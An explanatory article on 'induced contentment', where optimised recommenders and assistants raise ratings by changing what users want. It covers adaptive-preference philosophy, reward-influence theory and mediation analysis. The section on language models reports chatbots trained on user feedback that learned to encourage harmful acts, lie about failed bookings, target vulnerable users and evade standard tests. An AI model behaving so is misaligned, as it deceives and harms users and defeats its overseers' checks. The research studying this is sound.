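# Detecting induced contentment when satisfaction and retention metrics improve

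## Induced contentment, adaptive preferences and the metrics involved

Induced contentment is satisfaction that rises because a system changed what its users want or expect, not because it serves them better by the standards they would otherwise hold. It can occur in any service that adjusts automatically to its users' reactions, such as video and music recommenders, social media feeds and AI assistants. Operators judge these services mainly by ratings, retention and surveys. These measures depend on both the service and the people judging it, so a change in either can raise them. Philosophers and economists have studied a related problem, called adaptive preferences, since the early 1980s. People with few options often come to want little, and then report that they are content.

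In an invented example, subscribers to a video service watch a mixture of feature films, long documentaries, comedy and language lessons in January. They give videos an average of 3.8 stars out of five, and 60 per cent of new subscribers are still active six months after joining. A program decides which videos each subscriber sees first, and over the year it shifts towards whatever earns more stars and more return visits. By December the average rating is 4.2 stars and six-month retention is 68 per cent. Subscribers now watch mostly two-minute clips of a kind they already know. Many have dropped the language lessons, and when a long documentary comes up they find it slow and turn it off. Nobody complains, though most would have said in January that they did not want to end up watching like this. Both figures would also have risen if the program had instead got better at finding good films.

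### What the metrics record

A satisfaction rating is a user's judgment of a single item, reply or visit, given as stars, a thumbs up or down, or an answer to a question such as "How satisfied are you with this answer?" The operator averages the ratings from the users who give one.

Retention is the share of users who are still active after a set period. If 1,000 people join the video service in June and 680 of them are still watching in December, six-month retention is 68 per cent. The figure comes from logs, so it doesn't require a survey, but it doesn't show why people came back.

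The questions in a well-being survey are about the person's life rather than the service, such as how satisfied they are with life as a whole or how often they felt anxious last week. Respondents usually answer on a scale, often from 0 to 10, and each decides for themselves what a given score, such as 7, means.

An A/B test compares two versions of a service on any of these measures. The operator randomly assigns users to the current version, A, or a changed version, B, runs both for some days or weeks, and compares the averages. Because assignment is random, the two groups start out alike, and the operator can attribute any difference larger than chance would explain to the change. If B scores higher, the operator usually gives it to all users, and it becomes the baseline for the next test.

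The ranking program works with finer signals. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) observe in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that online platforms typically infer preferences from ratings or from behaviour, such as what a person has listened to, and that commercial recommenders aim at clicks, purchases and time on the platform. Brown (2025) reproduces a simplified scoring formula in *Recommended Selves*, a philosophical paper on social media feeds. An item's score is 1 times the probability of a like, plus 3 times the probability of a comment, 10 times the probability of a share and 4 times the expected viewing time, minus deductions for probable fake accounts, low-quality news and clickbait. Every term concerns the item or the user's next reaction to it, and none concerns what the user will want a year later.

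### Notation and conditions

Let π be the service at a given time and θ a person's standards, meaning the preferences, expectations, beliefs and mood that determine how they judge it. Y(π, θ) is the satisfaction that person reports with the service. The video service's dashboard shows the change in reported satisfaction from December to January, Y(π₁, θ₁) − Y(π₀, θ₀), during which both the service and the standards changed.

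People also change over a year for reasons of their own. So the comparison needs one more quantity, θ\*, the standards that the same people would hold in December had the optimised system not acted on them. With it, the rise on the dashboard splits into three parts:

Y(π₁, θ₁) − Y(π₀, θ₀) = [Y(π₁, θ\*) − Y(π₀, θ\*)] + [Y(π₁, θ₁) − Y(π₁, θ\*)] + [Y(π₀, θ\*) − Y(π₀, θ₀)]

The first bracket is the improvement in the service, judged by the standards users would otherwise hold. The second is the extra satisfaction that comes from the system having altered those standards. The third is the drift that would have happened anyway. Induced contentment lies in the second bracket, and it requires four things:

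1. The users' standards changed.
2. The optimised system caused the change, so that θ₁ differs from θ\*.
3. The metric rose because of it: Y(π₁, θ₁) is greater than Y(π₁, θ\*).
4. Users who still held the standards θ\* would not approve of the result, meaning both the service as it now is and the change in themselves.

The formula covers only the first three. Approval is a separate judgement, and two people with the same numbers could differ on it. "Otherwise" could mean a year on a fixed version of the service or a year without the service, and these may give different values of θ\*.

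Satisfaction can rise in this way while the service gets worse. In *The Standard of Living*, the economist Amartya Sen (1985) imagined a person who ranks all bundles of goods the same way in two periods but gets less utility from every bundle in the second. That person can have better goods in the second period, by their own ranking, and still get less utility than in the first. Lowered expectations have the opposite effect, so a person can get more utility from goods they rank lower. In the following table, users rate each version from 0 to 10. For simplicity, it assumes that their standards would not have changed without the system, so θ\* and θ₀ are the same.

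| Standards | January service, π₀ | December service, π₁ |
|---|---|---|
| θ\*, as they would otherwise be | 6 | 5 |
| θ₁, if expectations have fallen | 8 | 7 |
| θ₁, if tastes have changed | 5 | 7 |

In both cases the dashboard score rises from 6 to 7, because the service has lost one point by the old standards and the change in standards has added two. If expectations have fallen, users still rank the January service higher, and a side-by-side trial would show this. Users whose tastes have changed would prefer the December service in the same trial, and only people with the standards θ\* would object. Sen's remark that someone can still value a thing and yet have "learnt to be happy and satisfied without it" fits the case of fallen expectations.

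### Neighbouring cases

Real improvement belongs in the first bracket. The program finds better documentaries, and subscribers rate them higher by the standards they would have held anyway.

Flattery pleases users without changing them. An assistant that calls every draft essay excellent may get high ratings from a writer whose idea of a good essay has not changed. In the notation this looks like improvement, because Y, reported satisfaction, rises at fixed θ. Someone has to read the essays to tell the difference. When the praise stops, the ratings should fall back at once, whereas a user whose standards have changed will apply the new standards to other services too. Flattery can turn into induced contentment over time, because θ includes beliefs, and a writer who hears for a year that every draft is excellent may come to believe it.

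Ordinary habituation happens on any service. Users stop noticing an awkward menu, and the pleasure of a new feature wears off. This would also happen on a version that nobody optimised. So if θ\* stands for a year on a fixed version, it already includes habituation, and only a change beyond that counts.

A taste acquired through learning is harder to separate from induced contentment. A subscriber who knew nothing of silent film may come to love it after ten recommendations. Their standards changed, the system caused it, and their ratings rose, but the fourth condition is not met if they would have been glad beforehand to acquire the taste. The social theorist Jon Elster offers a more practical test in the essay *Sour grapes* (1982). He considers a farm labourer who prefers the country until he moves to the city, and then prefers the city. Sending him back to the country will restore his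 old preference if he had merely become resigned to where he was, but will not by itself restore it if he had learned something about city life. The corresponding experiment for the video service would return subscribers to the January version and wait to see whether their old preferences came back. Elster warns that the test is imperfect, because preferences due to addiction can also be irreversible and learning can sometimes reverse.

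### Sour grapes

The idea comes mainly from Elster's essay. In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes declares them sour. If welfare means getting what one wants, as utilitarians hold, the fox loses nothing by going without the grapes, since he does not want them. Elster objects that the fox thinks they are sour only because he is convinced he cannot have them, so his preference cannot justify keeping them from him. He called wants that people form this way "adaptive preferences". A chapter of his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) opens with the essay's question in almost the same words.

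Adaptive preferences start from the frustration of wanting many things one cannot have. The mind can relieve this tension without the person deciding to do so, through a causal process that Elster describes as taking place "behind my back". He contrasts this with deliberate character planning, in which a person recognizes their frustration, understands its cause, and sets out to change their own wants, as Stoic and Buddhist teachers recommend. An employee who misses a promotion may come to feel that the top job was not worth having, which is adaptation, or may rearrange their life to use the leisure that the lesser job allows, which is planning. The employee may instead come to believe that their superiors fear their ability, which distorts their perception of the situation but leaves the want unchanged.

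Adaptation usually lowers the value people place on what is out of reach, and it often goes too far, so that they want even less than they could have. In planning, people try to raise the value they place on what is within reach, and they can stop where they want. A subscriber with a new baby who decides to watch short clips for a while is planning. One who has lost patience for long films without deciding to is closer to adapting.

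Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three versions of the contrast between adaptive preferences and character planning in Elster's book, and rejects each. Character planning also has causes, so having causes does not distinguish adaptation from it. Most wants, including hunger and the wish to sleep, arise without conscious thought, so "unconscious" covers too much. Elster also proposes that drives shape adaptive preferences, while second-order preferences (preferences about one's own preferences) govern planning. Colburn answers with the example of a wife whose upbringing has left her with a second-order wish to be obedient. If that wish overrides her reluctance to wash the dishes, she hardly seems freer for it. Colburn's own criterion is covert influence. On this view, a preference is adaptive if the person is necessarily unaware of what explains it. If he is right,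 asking users whether a service has changed them will miss adaptive preferences.

Elster does not think satisfaction scores can settle the matter either. He writes that contentment from resignation may be "indistinguishable on the hedonometer", an imaginary instrument for measuring pleasure, from the satisfaction of autonomous wants. He tentatively suggests a test that needs only a person's preferences before and after their options change. Losing an option may make someone indifferent where they used to have a preference, or give them a preference where they had none, but it should not reverse a strict preference. A fox who liked raspberries better than strawberries has no reason to switch after giving up on grapes. Such a reversal suggests something other than sensible adjustment. For the video service, the test would use subscribers' choices among things that were available all along,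 such as two kinds of documentary.

### Deprived people who report contentment

Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum came to the problem through their work on poverty. In his lecture, Sen describes someone who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but satisfied with his lot because religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has taught him to be. Sen accepts that happiness is valuable but denies that it can be the only thing that counts in judging how well a person lives.

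Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes Jayamma, a labourer at a brick kiln in India who received less pay than the men for heavier work and had no chance of promotion. She did not protest or spend energy being upset, because she thought this was how things were and would remain. Nussbaum also met women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh who were severely malnourished and whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme arrived, they had apparently felt no anger about this and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they washed more often, kept flies off their food and petitioned the local government for water and electricity. Their discontent also rose sharply, so satisfaction surveys taken before and after the programme would probably have made it look like a failure.

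Nussbaum also reports a survey that Sen used, conducted near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine. In it, 45.6 per cent of widowers called their own health "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5 per cent of widows, although widows tended to be worse off in health and nutrition. In Nussbaum's account, the widows' answers are compared with the condition of widows in general, not with medical examinations of the same women, so the survey shows a striking mismatch but not how far each respondent misjudged her health.

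These cases are broader than Elster's. His fox wanted the grapes before giving them up, while many of the women had never known anything else and so had no earlier desire to lose. The same is true of a subscriber who joined the video service at twelve and grew up with its recommendations. Such a subscriber has no earlier standards to compare against, so the definition of induced contentment includes the standards people would otherwise hold as well as those they used to have.

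Sen and Nussbaum could compare people's reports with outside measures such as food, clean water or wages. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* similarly describes adaptation as subjective well-being that is higher than objective circumstances warrant. A video service has few such measures, since nobody can examine a subscriber and establish how many documentaries they need. Much of the comparison therefore has to rely on θ\*, which nobody observes directly.

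### Who gains from the adaptation

In the classic cases, people adapt to a constraint. Rulers benefit when their subjects are content with little, but Elster denies that this benefit explains the contentment. In his account, subjects become content because permanent frustration would be psychologically intolerable to them. He also doubts that rulers could produce this contentment by deliberately aiming at it. John Stuart Mill took a different view of the position of women. In a passage that Nussbaum quotes, he says that men wanted women's "sentiments" as well as their obedience, and turned the whole force of education to that purpose.

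In Elster's scheme, adaptive preferences arise within the person, while manipulation is the deliberate work of someone else. An optimised service fits neither description well. The program keeps whatever raised the score, including anything that raised it by changing the users. The gain then partly explains the change in users, even if no one at the company intended that change or knows about it. Induced contentment has an outside cause, like manipulation, but it needs no manipulator. Elster's own boundary is not entirely stable, since *The Market and the Forum* (Elster, 1986) counts adaptation itself among the processes in which preferences change because of something outside the person.

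Unlike the fox, who cannot reach the grapes, a subscriber can search for a documentary or cancel the subscription. In his 1982 essay, Elster proposes this kind of freedom as a test for ruling out adaptive preferences. If someone wants to do a thing and is free either to do it or not to do it, necessity cannot have shaped the want. Most subscribers would pass this test. Elster adds, however, that the want may still come from some other disreputable mechanism, and that the person has to know that they are free. A subscriber who has not seen a long documentary in the feed for ten months may no longer know that the catalogue has any.

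## How optimisation changes what users want

Optimising a service can change its users in several ways. A program that optimises for long-term satisfaction can lower satisfaction now if that makes users easier to please later. A program that optimises only for the next click can still shift people's interests, because each click affects both the next recommendation and the person who sees it. A company can also favour versions of its product that change users, just by launching whichever version scored best. Theory and simulation support these mechanisms better than experiments with people do. Displayed ratings can change the ratings people give within a single session, but slanted video recommendations have barely changed political opinions.

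### Planning over a long horizon

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over a series of steps. For a recommender, an action is a choice of video, and the reward is usually a click or viewing time. The horizon is the number of steps over which the program adds up its rewards. Researchers usually describe the problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states, the available actions, the probability of each next state and a reward function that scores each step. Because the reward function is fixed, this description doesn't account for users whose tastes change.

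Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the description to cover them. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world, such as what is in the catalogue and what the user has already watched.
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the user. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how the user evaluates a step, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions, so it matches what the notation above calls standards.
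- A, the actions open to the program.
- T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ), the probability that action aₜ leads to a particular next state of the world and a particular next state of the user.
- R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ), the reward for a step as a user in cognitive state θ would score it.

The transition rule T treats the user as part of the environment, so an action can change θ just as it can change the viewing history. Two cognitive states may also score the same step differently, and a designer has to choose which score counts. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning generally take each click as it comes, from the user as they are at that moment. With some simplification, Carroll and colleagues argue, this amounts to maximising what they call the real-time reward:

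U_RT = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ), summed from t = 0 to t = H − 1

H is the horizon, and θₜ is the user's cognitive state at step t. A program that searches for the highest total score may select a sequence of actions that changes θ if this raises later scores, even though the formula has no explicit term for changing the user.

Their main example concerns a user called Bob, who starts out not wanting to see conspiracy theories. At each step the program can show him some or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Bob scores the first act of influence at −100, because he still has his original standards. He scores each later one at +100. If doing nothing scores zero, a program that influences him at every step gets these totals:

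| Number of steps | Total as Bob scores each step at the time | Total by Bob's original standards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | 0 | −200 |
| 3 | +100 | −300 |
| 10 | +800 | −1,000 |

With a horizon of one step, influencing Bob scores worse than doing nothing. With two steps the scores are equal, and with any longer horizon the best policy is to influence him every time. The dashboard would show the middle column. By the standards Bob would otherwise hold, each later step is 100 points worse than doing nothing, but the change in his standards adds 200 points, so his reported satisfaction is 100 points higher.

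Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with a policy that always does nothing. A program influences the user if θ develops differently than it would under that policy. This is one way to define θ\*, the standards people would hold otherwise, as those they would hold without the service. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal for it influences the user.

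The example depends on invented numbers, but Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result. They consider a user with two possible cognitive states, where one action moves the user permanently from the first to the second. If the program can earn a higher average reward per step after the change than it ever could without it, then every optimal policy makes the change when the horizon is long enough. This is because the program loses reward once to make the change but gains reward repeatedly afterwards. If it loses 20 points and raises the average from 5 to 5.1, it recovers the loss after 200 steps. The theorem doesn't cover Bob, since he can change back, and it doesn't establish that users of a real service can be moved to such a state.

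Shortening the horizon can reduce the incentive to influence users, because the program has less time to influence them and benefit from it, but it doesn't remove the incentive for influence that raises the score immediately. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, clickbait scores highly at once but leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations. A program with a one-step horizon always chooses clickbait, while one with a longer horizon learns to avoid it. They note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Lengthening the horizon can therefore remove one incentive to influence users and create another.

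### Feedback loops without planning

The scoring formula Brown reproduces does not reward a program for taking a loss now to make a gain next month, but the program can still change users' preferences if those depend on what they see.

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models this as a loop. A user has some level of interest in each item, positive or negative. The recommender shows a few items, the user clicks on some of them, and the recommender updates its estimates. In the paper's simulations, clicks also change the user's interests. When interest in an item is self-reinforcing, a click raises it by a small fixed amount and not clicking lowers it by the same amount.

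If that amount is 0.01, near the top of the range they use, and interest in short clips starts at 0.5, their formula gives the user a probability of about 62 per cent of clicking on a clip. Interest therefore rises more often than it falls, and each rise makes the next click more likely. On the average path, showing clips 500 times is alone enough to raise interest to about 3.7 and the probability of a click to about 98 per cent. If interest in documentaries started at −0.5, it would fall just as far over 500 showings, and the probability of a click would drop from 38 per cent to 2 per cent.

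Jiang and colleagues compared five recommenders, each showing five items at a time, over 5,000 steps and averaged the results of 30 runs. Users' interests moved to extremes fastest under a recommender that knew which interests grew most quickly and always served those items. The second fastest was a recommender that knew the user's current interests exactly and served the favourites. Two standard learning methods, which estimate interests from clicks and sometimes try less certain items, were slower. Under all four, both the items served and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the five items with the strongest positive reinforcement. Random recommendations also pushed interests to extremes, but much more slowly. In this model, the tendency towards extremes comes from the user, and the recommender controls only how fast it happens, with better predictions speeding it up.

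They also prove that interests can drift without limit under a mild condition, which is that interest always has some chance of rising when it is above a certain level and some chance of falling when it is below. A random walk, with equal chances of moving up and down, meets this condition, so the theorem can hold without any self-reinforcement. Their proof that interest goes to an extreme and stays there needs a stronger condition, which is that interest tends to rise at high levels and fall at low levels. The model also treats items as independent of one another. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) objects that this conflicts with collaborative filtering, which recommends items to a person based on what similar people chose.

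Much therefore depends on whether interests reinforce themselves or return to where they were. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) assumes that they return. In its model, a person's opinion, on a scale from −1 to 1, is a weighted average of their original opinion, the opinions around them and the content they have just consumed. In the simplest version, which has no social network, the person's own latest opinion replaces other people's. If the weights are 0.4 for the original opinion, 0.3 for the latest one and 0.3 for the content, someone who starts at 0 and always clicks on content at 1 settles at about 0.43. If they then stop clicking, their opinion falls below 0.04 in three steps.

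Mollabagher and Naghizadeh use this model to study users who protect themselves. Each time such a user's opinion has moved too far from their original one, they become less likely to click. If the recommendations and friends' opinions are far enough from the user's original opinion, the probability of clicking falls towards zero and the recommender loses its direct influence. Friends who keep watching the recommended content may still pass on some of that influence. The strategy requires users to know what they originally thought and to notice that their opinion has changed. If Colburn is right that adaptive preferences work covertly, the users most affected would be the least able to use this strategy.

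Users can also fail to steer a recommender away from content they do not really want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) separates a deliberate decision to start watching from an impulsive process that determines how long the viewing lasts. For example, a tempting clip might hold a viewer for 20 minutes and a documentary for 10, though the viewer gets more out of the documentary. A recommender that maximises viewing time will favour documentaries for this viewer only if the viewer turns down the clips more than half the time. Refusing a clip means giving something up now for better recommendations later, so it is worthwhile only for viewers who look far enough ahead, and the rest keep getting clips. In the model, a small deliberate signal, such as an extra click to express disinterest, makes steering much easier.

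Shirali holds interests fixed within each session, so these viewers get the wrong videos while their interests stay the same. If interest also grew with exposure, as in Jiang and colleagues' simulations, the viewers might come to want the clips, and the recommender's mistake would no longer show up in the data.

### Selection by product decisions

A company also optimises when it launches the winners of its A/B tests. A version can win partly because it made users less demanding, even if its ranking program never plans ahead.

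Launching only the changes that raise ratings can make users easier to please, even if the proposals have no overall tendency to do so. Suppose each proposed change affects the average rating both by making the service better or worse and by making users easier or harder to please. Across all proposals, the two effects are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero, and their standard deviations are 0.03 stars for the service and 0.01 stars for the users. If the company launches every change whose total effect is positive, the effect on users supplies 0.01² ÷ (0.03² + 0.01²), or 10 per cent, of the average gain. A rise from 3.8 to 4.2 stars made up entirely of such launches would include 0.04 stars of induced contentment.

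The length of a test limits which changes in users the company can select for. In a two-week trial, changes in users can affect the result only if they appear within two weeks. If managers choose between versions by six-month retention, changes that take up to six months to appear can affect their choice, even when the ranking program in each version is optimised only for the next click.

The closest experiments concern machine learning rather than companies. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a recommender judged by how well it predicts clicks can improve by predicting better or by making users more predictable. They call an incentive hidden if the learning algorithm would not learn to act on it even with unlimited training. A short-sighted algorithm can hide the incentive to change users because it ignores the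 later benefit. They tested whether a second layer of selection would lead the algorithm to act on that incentive.

Krueger and colleagues' test is a game in which a program plays against its own previous move. Compared with defecting, cooperating lowers the program's current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by one point. A program that always cooperates averages zero per round, while one that always defects averages −0.5. Since each program learns only from its current reward, it should defect, and ordinary versions almost always did. The researchers then trained many programs side by side, repeatedly replacing the worst-scoring 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent. In large populations, programs often learned to cooperate. Each program still learned only from its current reward, but the copying favoured those that had raised their next reward by cooperating.

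Some short-sighted programs cooperated even without this copying. In three of five runs of a common method called Q-learning, the program went on cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. A program that rarely changes its move mostly cooperates after cooperating, which scores zero, or defects after defecting, which scores −0.5. It can therefore learn, without looking ahead, that cooperating is better.

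Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender. Showing users a type of article always increased their interest in it, and users who disliked what they saw became less likely to return. Twenty recommenders learned in parallel, with copying between them every ten steps. They became accurate sooner than recommenders trained without copying, and their users' interests moved faster and further. The population of users also changed faster, usually until a single type remained. The extra shift appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate. Below that level, those trained with copying changed users less than those trained without it.

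The simulation by Krueger and colleagues resembles product testing in that both keep the high scorers, whatever the reason for their scores. But companies compare far fewer versions, and people can reject a version they think is bad for users. The simulation also assumes that articles change users' interests, so its results show how selection exploits that effect but not how large it is in real people.

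### Displayed ratings and users' own ratings

Laboratory experiments show that a recommender can change the ratings people give. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) reports three of them. In the first, participants rated 105 television shows and then all watched the same episode. Some saw an artificial system rating of 4.5 stars for the episode, and others saw 1.5 stars. Everyone then gave their own rating (described by Adomavicius in *Understanding the Implications of Recommender Systems on Our Views and Behaviors*).

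The displayed rating acted as an anchor, pulling participants' own ratings towards it. Everyone watched the same episode, so a difference in its quality cannot explain the result. In the third experiment, individual participants shifted their ratings in proportion to the distortion in the displayed one. The effect also depended on how reliable people thought the system was, which suggests that they treated the displayed rating as information about the programme and were not merely repeating it.

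The participants rated the programmes straight after watching, so the experiments do not show a lasting change in taste. An anchor might change how much people enjoy a programme, or only how many stars they give it. ERIM's *Understanding the Effects of Recommender Systems on Consumer Views and Behaviors*, the abstract of a talk on this line of research, reports that displayed recommendations also affected how much people were willing to pay, which suggests that the effect is not limited to how people use the rating scale.

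A recommender that learns from these ratings is partly learning from its own influence on them. If it displays 4.5 stars and viewers move their ratings towards 4.5, its prediction seems more accurate than it was. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) shows that biased ratings affect a recommender's predictive performance. Correcting the ratings afterwards works poorly, probably because the strength of the anchoring effect varies between users and items. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, reports a further experiment in which graphical displays distorted ratings less than numerical ones, but no display removed the bias.

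### Language models trained on user feedback

Developers can train AI assistants on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated this process in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had safety training, and used other language models to simulate the users and their feedback. Each round of training made well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and the updated chatbot then talked to the simulated users again. The conversations began from 128,000 different prompts in four kinds of setting.

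A therapy chatbot learned to encourage users who said they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, because they rated it well when it supported them. A chatbot answering political questions learned to agree with even the most extreme views. A booking chatbot, whose reservation tool failed without the user seeing it, learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. These behaviours emerged within a few rounds of training. Similar training also increased problematic behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

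Most of what the chatbot learned in Williams and colleagues' simulations was flattery or deception, which raised ratings without changing users' standards. The fourth setting comes closer to induced contentment. Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks. More of them went ahead, had a good experience and gave higher ratings later in the conversation. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic. The simulation also determines how users react, so it can show that a chatbot will learn to exploit a weakness in users, but not how common that weakness is.

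In a further version of the therapy setting, the chatbot learned to give harmful encouragement even though only 2 per cent of users rewarded it. It learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language detected no difference between this model and the original.

Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little to reduce it, even when they made up as much as 75 per cent of the training data. Williams and colleagues also used another model to remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from lying about reservations, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. The researchers usually evaluated the version with the highest user ratings, reasoning that a developer would choose it, so their results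 reflect that choice as well as the training.

In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. When they tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. Their results are therefore stronger evidence for the danger of short-sighted optimisation than for the danger of long-term planning. The experiments also involved no real users, but Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues (2024) in which training on feedback from human evaluators led language models to mislead those evaluators about factual and coding questions.

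Paid evaluators have some protection because a model usually has no information about the individual who will judge its answer. Users of personalised assistants lack that protection. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that training on averaged preferences fits few people well, and that assistants should keep learning from each user's ratings, edits and engagement. She counts manipulation and the locking-in of values among the risks, but considers them manageable if every assistant keeps to the same safety limits. She sees telling stable signals from passing noise as the key challenge in tracking changing preferences. But a preference that the assistant produced could also be stable, and this test would not distinguish it from the user's own.

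### Political opinions on YouTube

The largest experiments with real people found little change. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues ran four experiments with 8,883 participants in total, who used a website built to resemble YouTube with videos about gun control or the minimum wage.

In the first three experiments, participants answered questions about their opinions and returned a week later to watch videos. The researchers assigned the first video at random, and participants chose each later one from four recommendations. In the slanted version, three of the four took the same side as the video just watched, compared with two in the balanced version. Participants watched up to five videos, for an average of 23 minutes according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*,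 and then answered another survey. In the fourth experiment, the researchers assigned fixed sequences of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level.

The recommendations changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed on the site, but had almost no effect on their policy opinions, hostility towards the other political side or attitudes to mainstream media. The starting video did affect political moderates, so the surveys could register at least some changes. Liu and colleagues also made the slanted recommendations more one-sided than YouTube's own were at the time. The results are good evidence against the claim that a short session of slanted recommendations radicalises large numbers of people.

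The change in viewing does not show a change in taste. Someone who chooses at random from a list in which three of four videos take one side will watch more videos from that side without liking them any better. The surveys measured political attitudes, which may be easier or harder to change than patience with long documentaries or expectations of a video service.

Liu and colleagues caution that their experiments cannot rule out effects from long exposure. A shift too small to measure after 23 minutes could grow over hundreds of sessions if interests reinforce themselves, or fade between sessions if people return to their original views. In an earlier version of the paper, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (2023), Liu, Baum and colleagues note that academic experiments can feasibly detect only effects above a certain size.

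Two other studies that Liu and colleagues review also weigh against runaway change. Haroon and colleagues followed more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users and nudged them towards more balanced news. Their viewing changed, but the researchers detected no change in their attitudes. Hosseinmardi and colleagues used automated accounts that imitated real users' histories, and found that YouTube's recommendations soon stopped reflecting an extremist history once an account switched to moderate videos. Because automated accounts have no tastes to change, this second study tests only how the recommender responds to what users watch.

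The slanted recommendations in Liu and colleagues' experiments followed a fixed rule, whereas the chatbots in Williams and colleagues' simulations searched for profitable ways to change their particular users. An average can also hide a strong effect on a few people, and Liu and colleagues say they cannot exclude effects on small, susceptible groups. If 2 per cent of their participants, about 178 people across four experiments, each moved by a full point on an opinion scale and nobody else moved, the average would change by only 0.02 points.

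## How a change in users raises satisfaction, retention and survey scores

An ordinary product test measures only the combined effect of changes in the service and changes in the people who judge it. Average satisfaction can also rise because unhappy users have left, or because people now give high scores more readily. Ratings, retention and well-being surveys combine these effects in different ways. Studies of AI chatbots show that users' standards can shift enough to hide a large improvement, and that users often approve of conversations that may mislead them. No study described here follows one group of users through the whole sequence of induced contentment.

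### Splitting the rise in two

Suppose the video service tests a new ranking program, π₁, on half its subscribers for six months while the other half stay on the old one, π₀. At the end, subscribers on the old program (group A) have the standards θ₀, and those on the new program (group B) have the standards θ₁. Any drift that would have happened anyway affects both groups, so it cancels out in the comparison, and θ₀ takes the place of θ\* in the earlier formula.

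The difference between the groups is Y(π₁, θ₁) − Y(π₀, θ₀). To split it, add and subtract Y(π₁, θ₀), the score the new version would get from people whose standards it had not altered:

Y(π₁, θ₁) − Y(π₀, θ₀) = [Y(π₁, θ₀) − Y(π₀, θ₀)] + [Y(π₁, θ₁) − Y(π₁, θ₀)]

The first bracket is the service change and the second is the standards change. The following scores out of ten are invented:

| Standards | Old version, π₀ | New version, π₁ |
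|---|---|---|
| θ₀, after six months on the old version | 6.0 (group A) | 5.5 (nobody reports this) |
| θ₁, after six months on the new version | unknown (nobody reports this) | 7.2 (group B) |

The dashboard shows a rise of 1.2 points. The change in service contributes 5.5 − 6.0, or −0.5, and the change in subscribers' standards contributes 7.2 − 5.5, or 1.7. The new version is therefore worse by the standards subscribers would otherwise hold, and the score rose only because their standards changed.

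The unknown score is the one group B would give the old version if they went back to it. If their tastes have changed, it might be 6.2. By their new standards, the service has then improved by 1.0, and the change in standards, measured on the old version, adds only 0.2. These also add up to 1.2, so both splits fit the total. The right split is the one that measures the service's improvement by the standards people would otherwise hold, because induced contentment is defined in terms of those standards.

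Statisticians study this kind of split as mediation, where a treatment affects an outcome partly through an intermediate variable. Here the treatment is the new version and the intermediate variable is the user's standards. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022) gives the standard terms, which come from Robins and Greenland (1992). The service change corresponds to their "pure direct effect", and the standards change to their "total indirect effect".

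*Testing Full Mediation of Treatment Effects and the Identifiability of Causal Mechanisms* (2026) points out that the two parts add up to the total only when analysts evaluate them at opposite treatment states. An analyst who judges the service change by the old standards has to measure the standards change on the new version. In the changed-tastes example, adding the service change of −0.5 to the standards change of 0.2 measured on the old version would give −0.3 instead of 1.2. The 1.5-point difference arises because the new tastes suit the new version in particular.

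### Why an ordinary A/B test returns only the total

Random assignment makes the two groups alike on the first day of the test, but six months of using the new version changes group B's standards. By the end, group A is judging the old version by θ₀ and group B is judging the new version by θ₁. The difference in their scores, 7.2 − 6.0 = 1.2, is a correct estimate of the new version's total effect. But nobody in the test has used the new version for six months and kept the standards θ₀, so the test can't separate the effect of the changed standards from the rest.

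A larger test would have the same gap. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) explains that random assignment identifies the total effect but not its two parts, because each part depends on a combination of conditions that nobody experiences. On a scale from 0 to 10, the missing score could be anything from 0 to 10, so the test is compatible with a service change anywhere between −6 and +4. Analysts can sometimes narrow these limits enough to exclude zero if they also measure the intermediate variable, in this case standards, but a dashboard that records only satisfaction doesn't include it.

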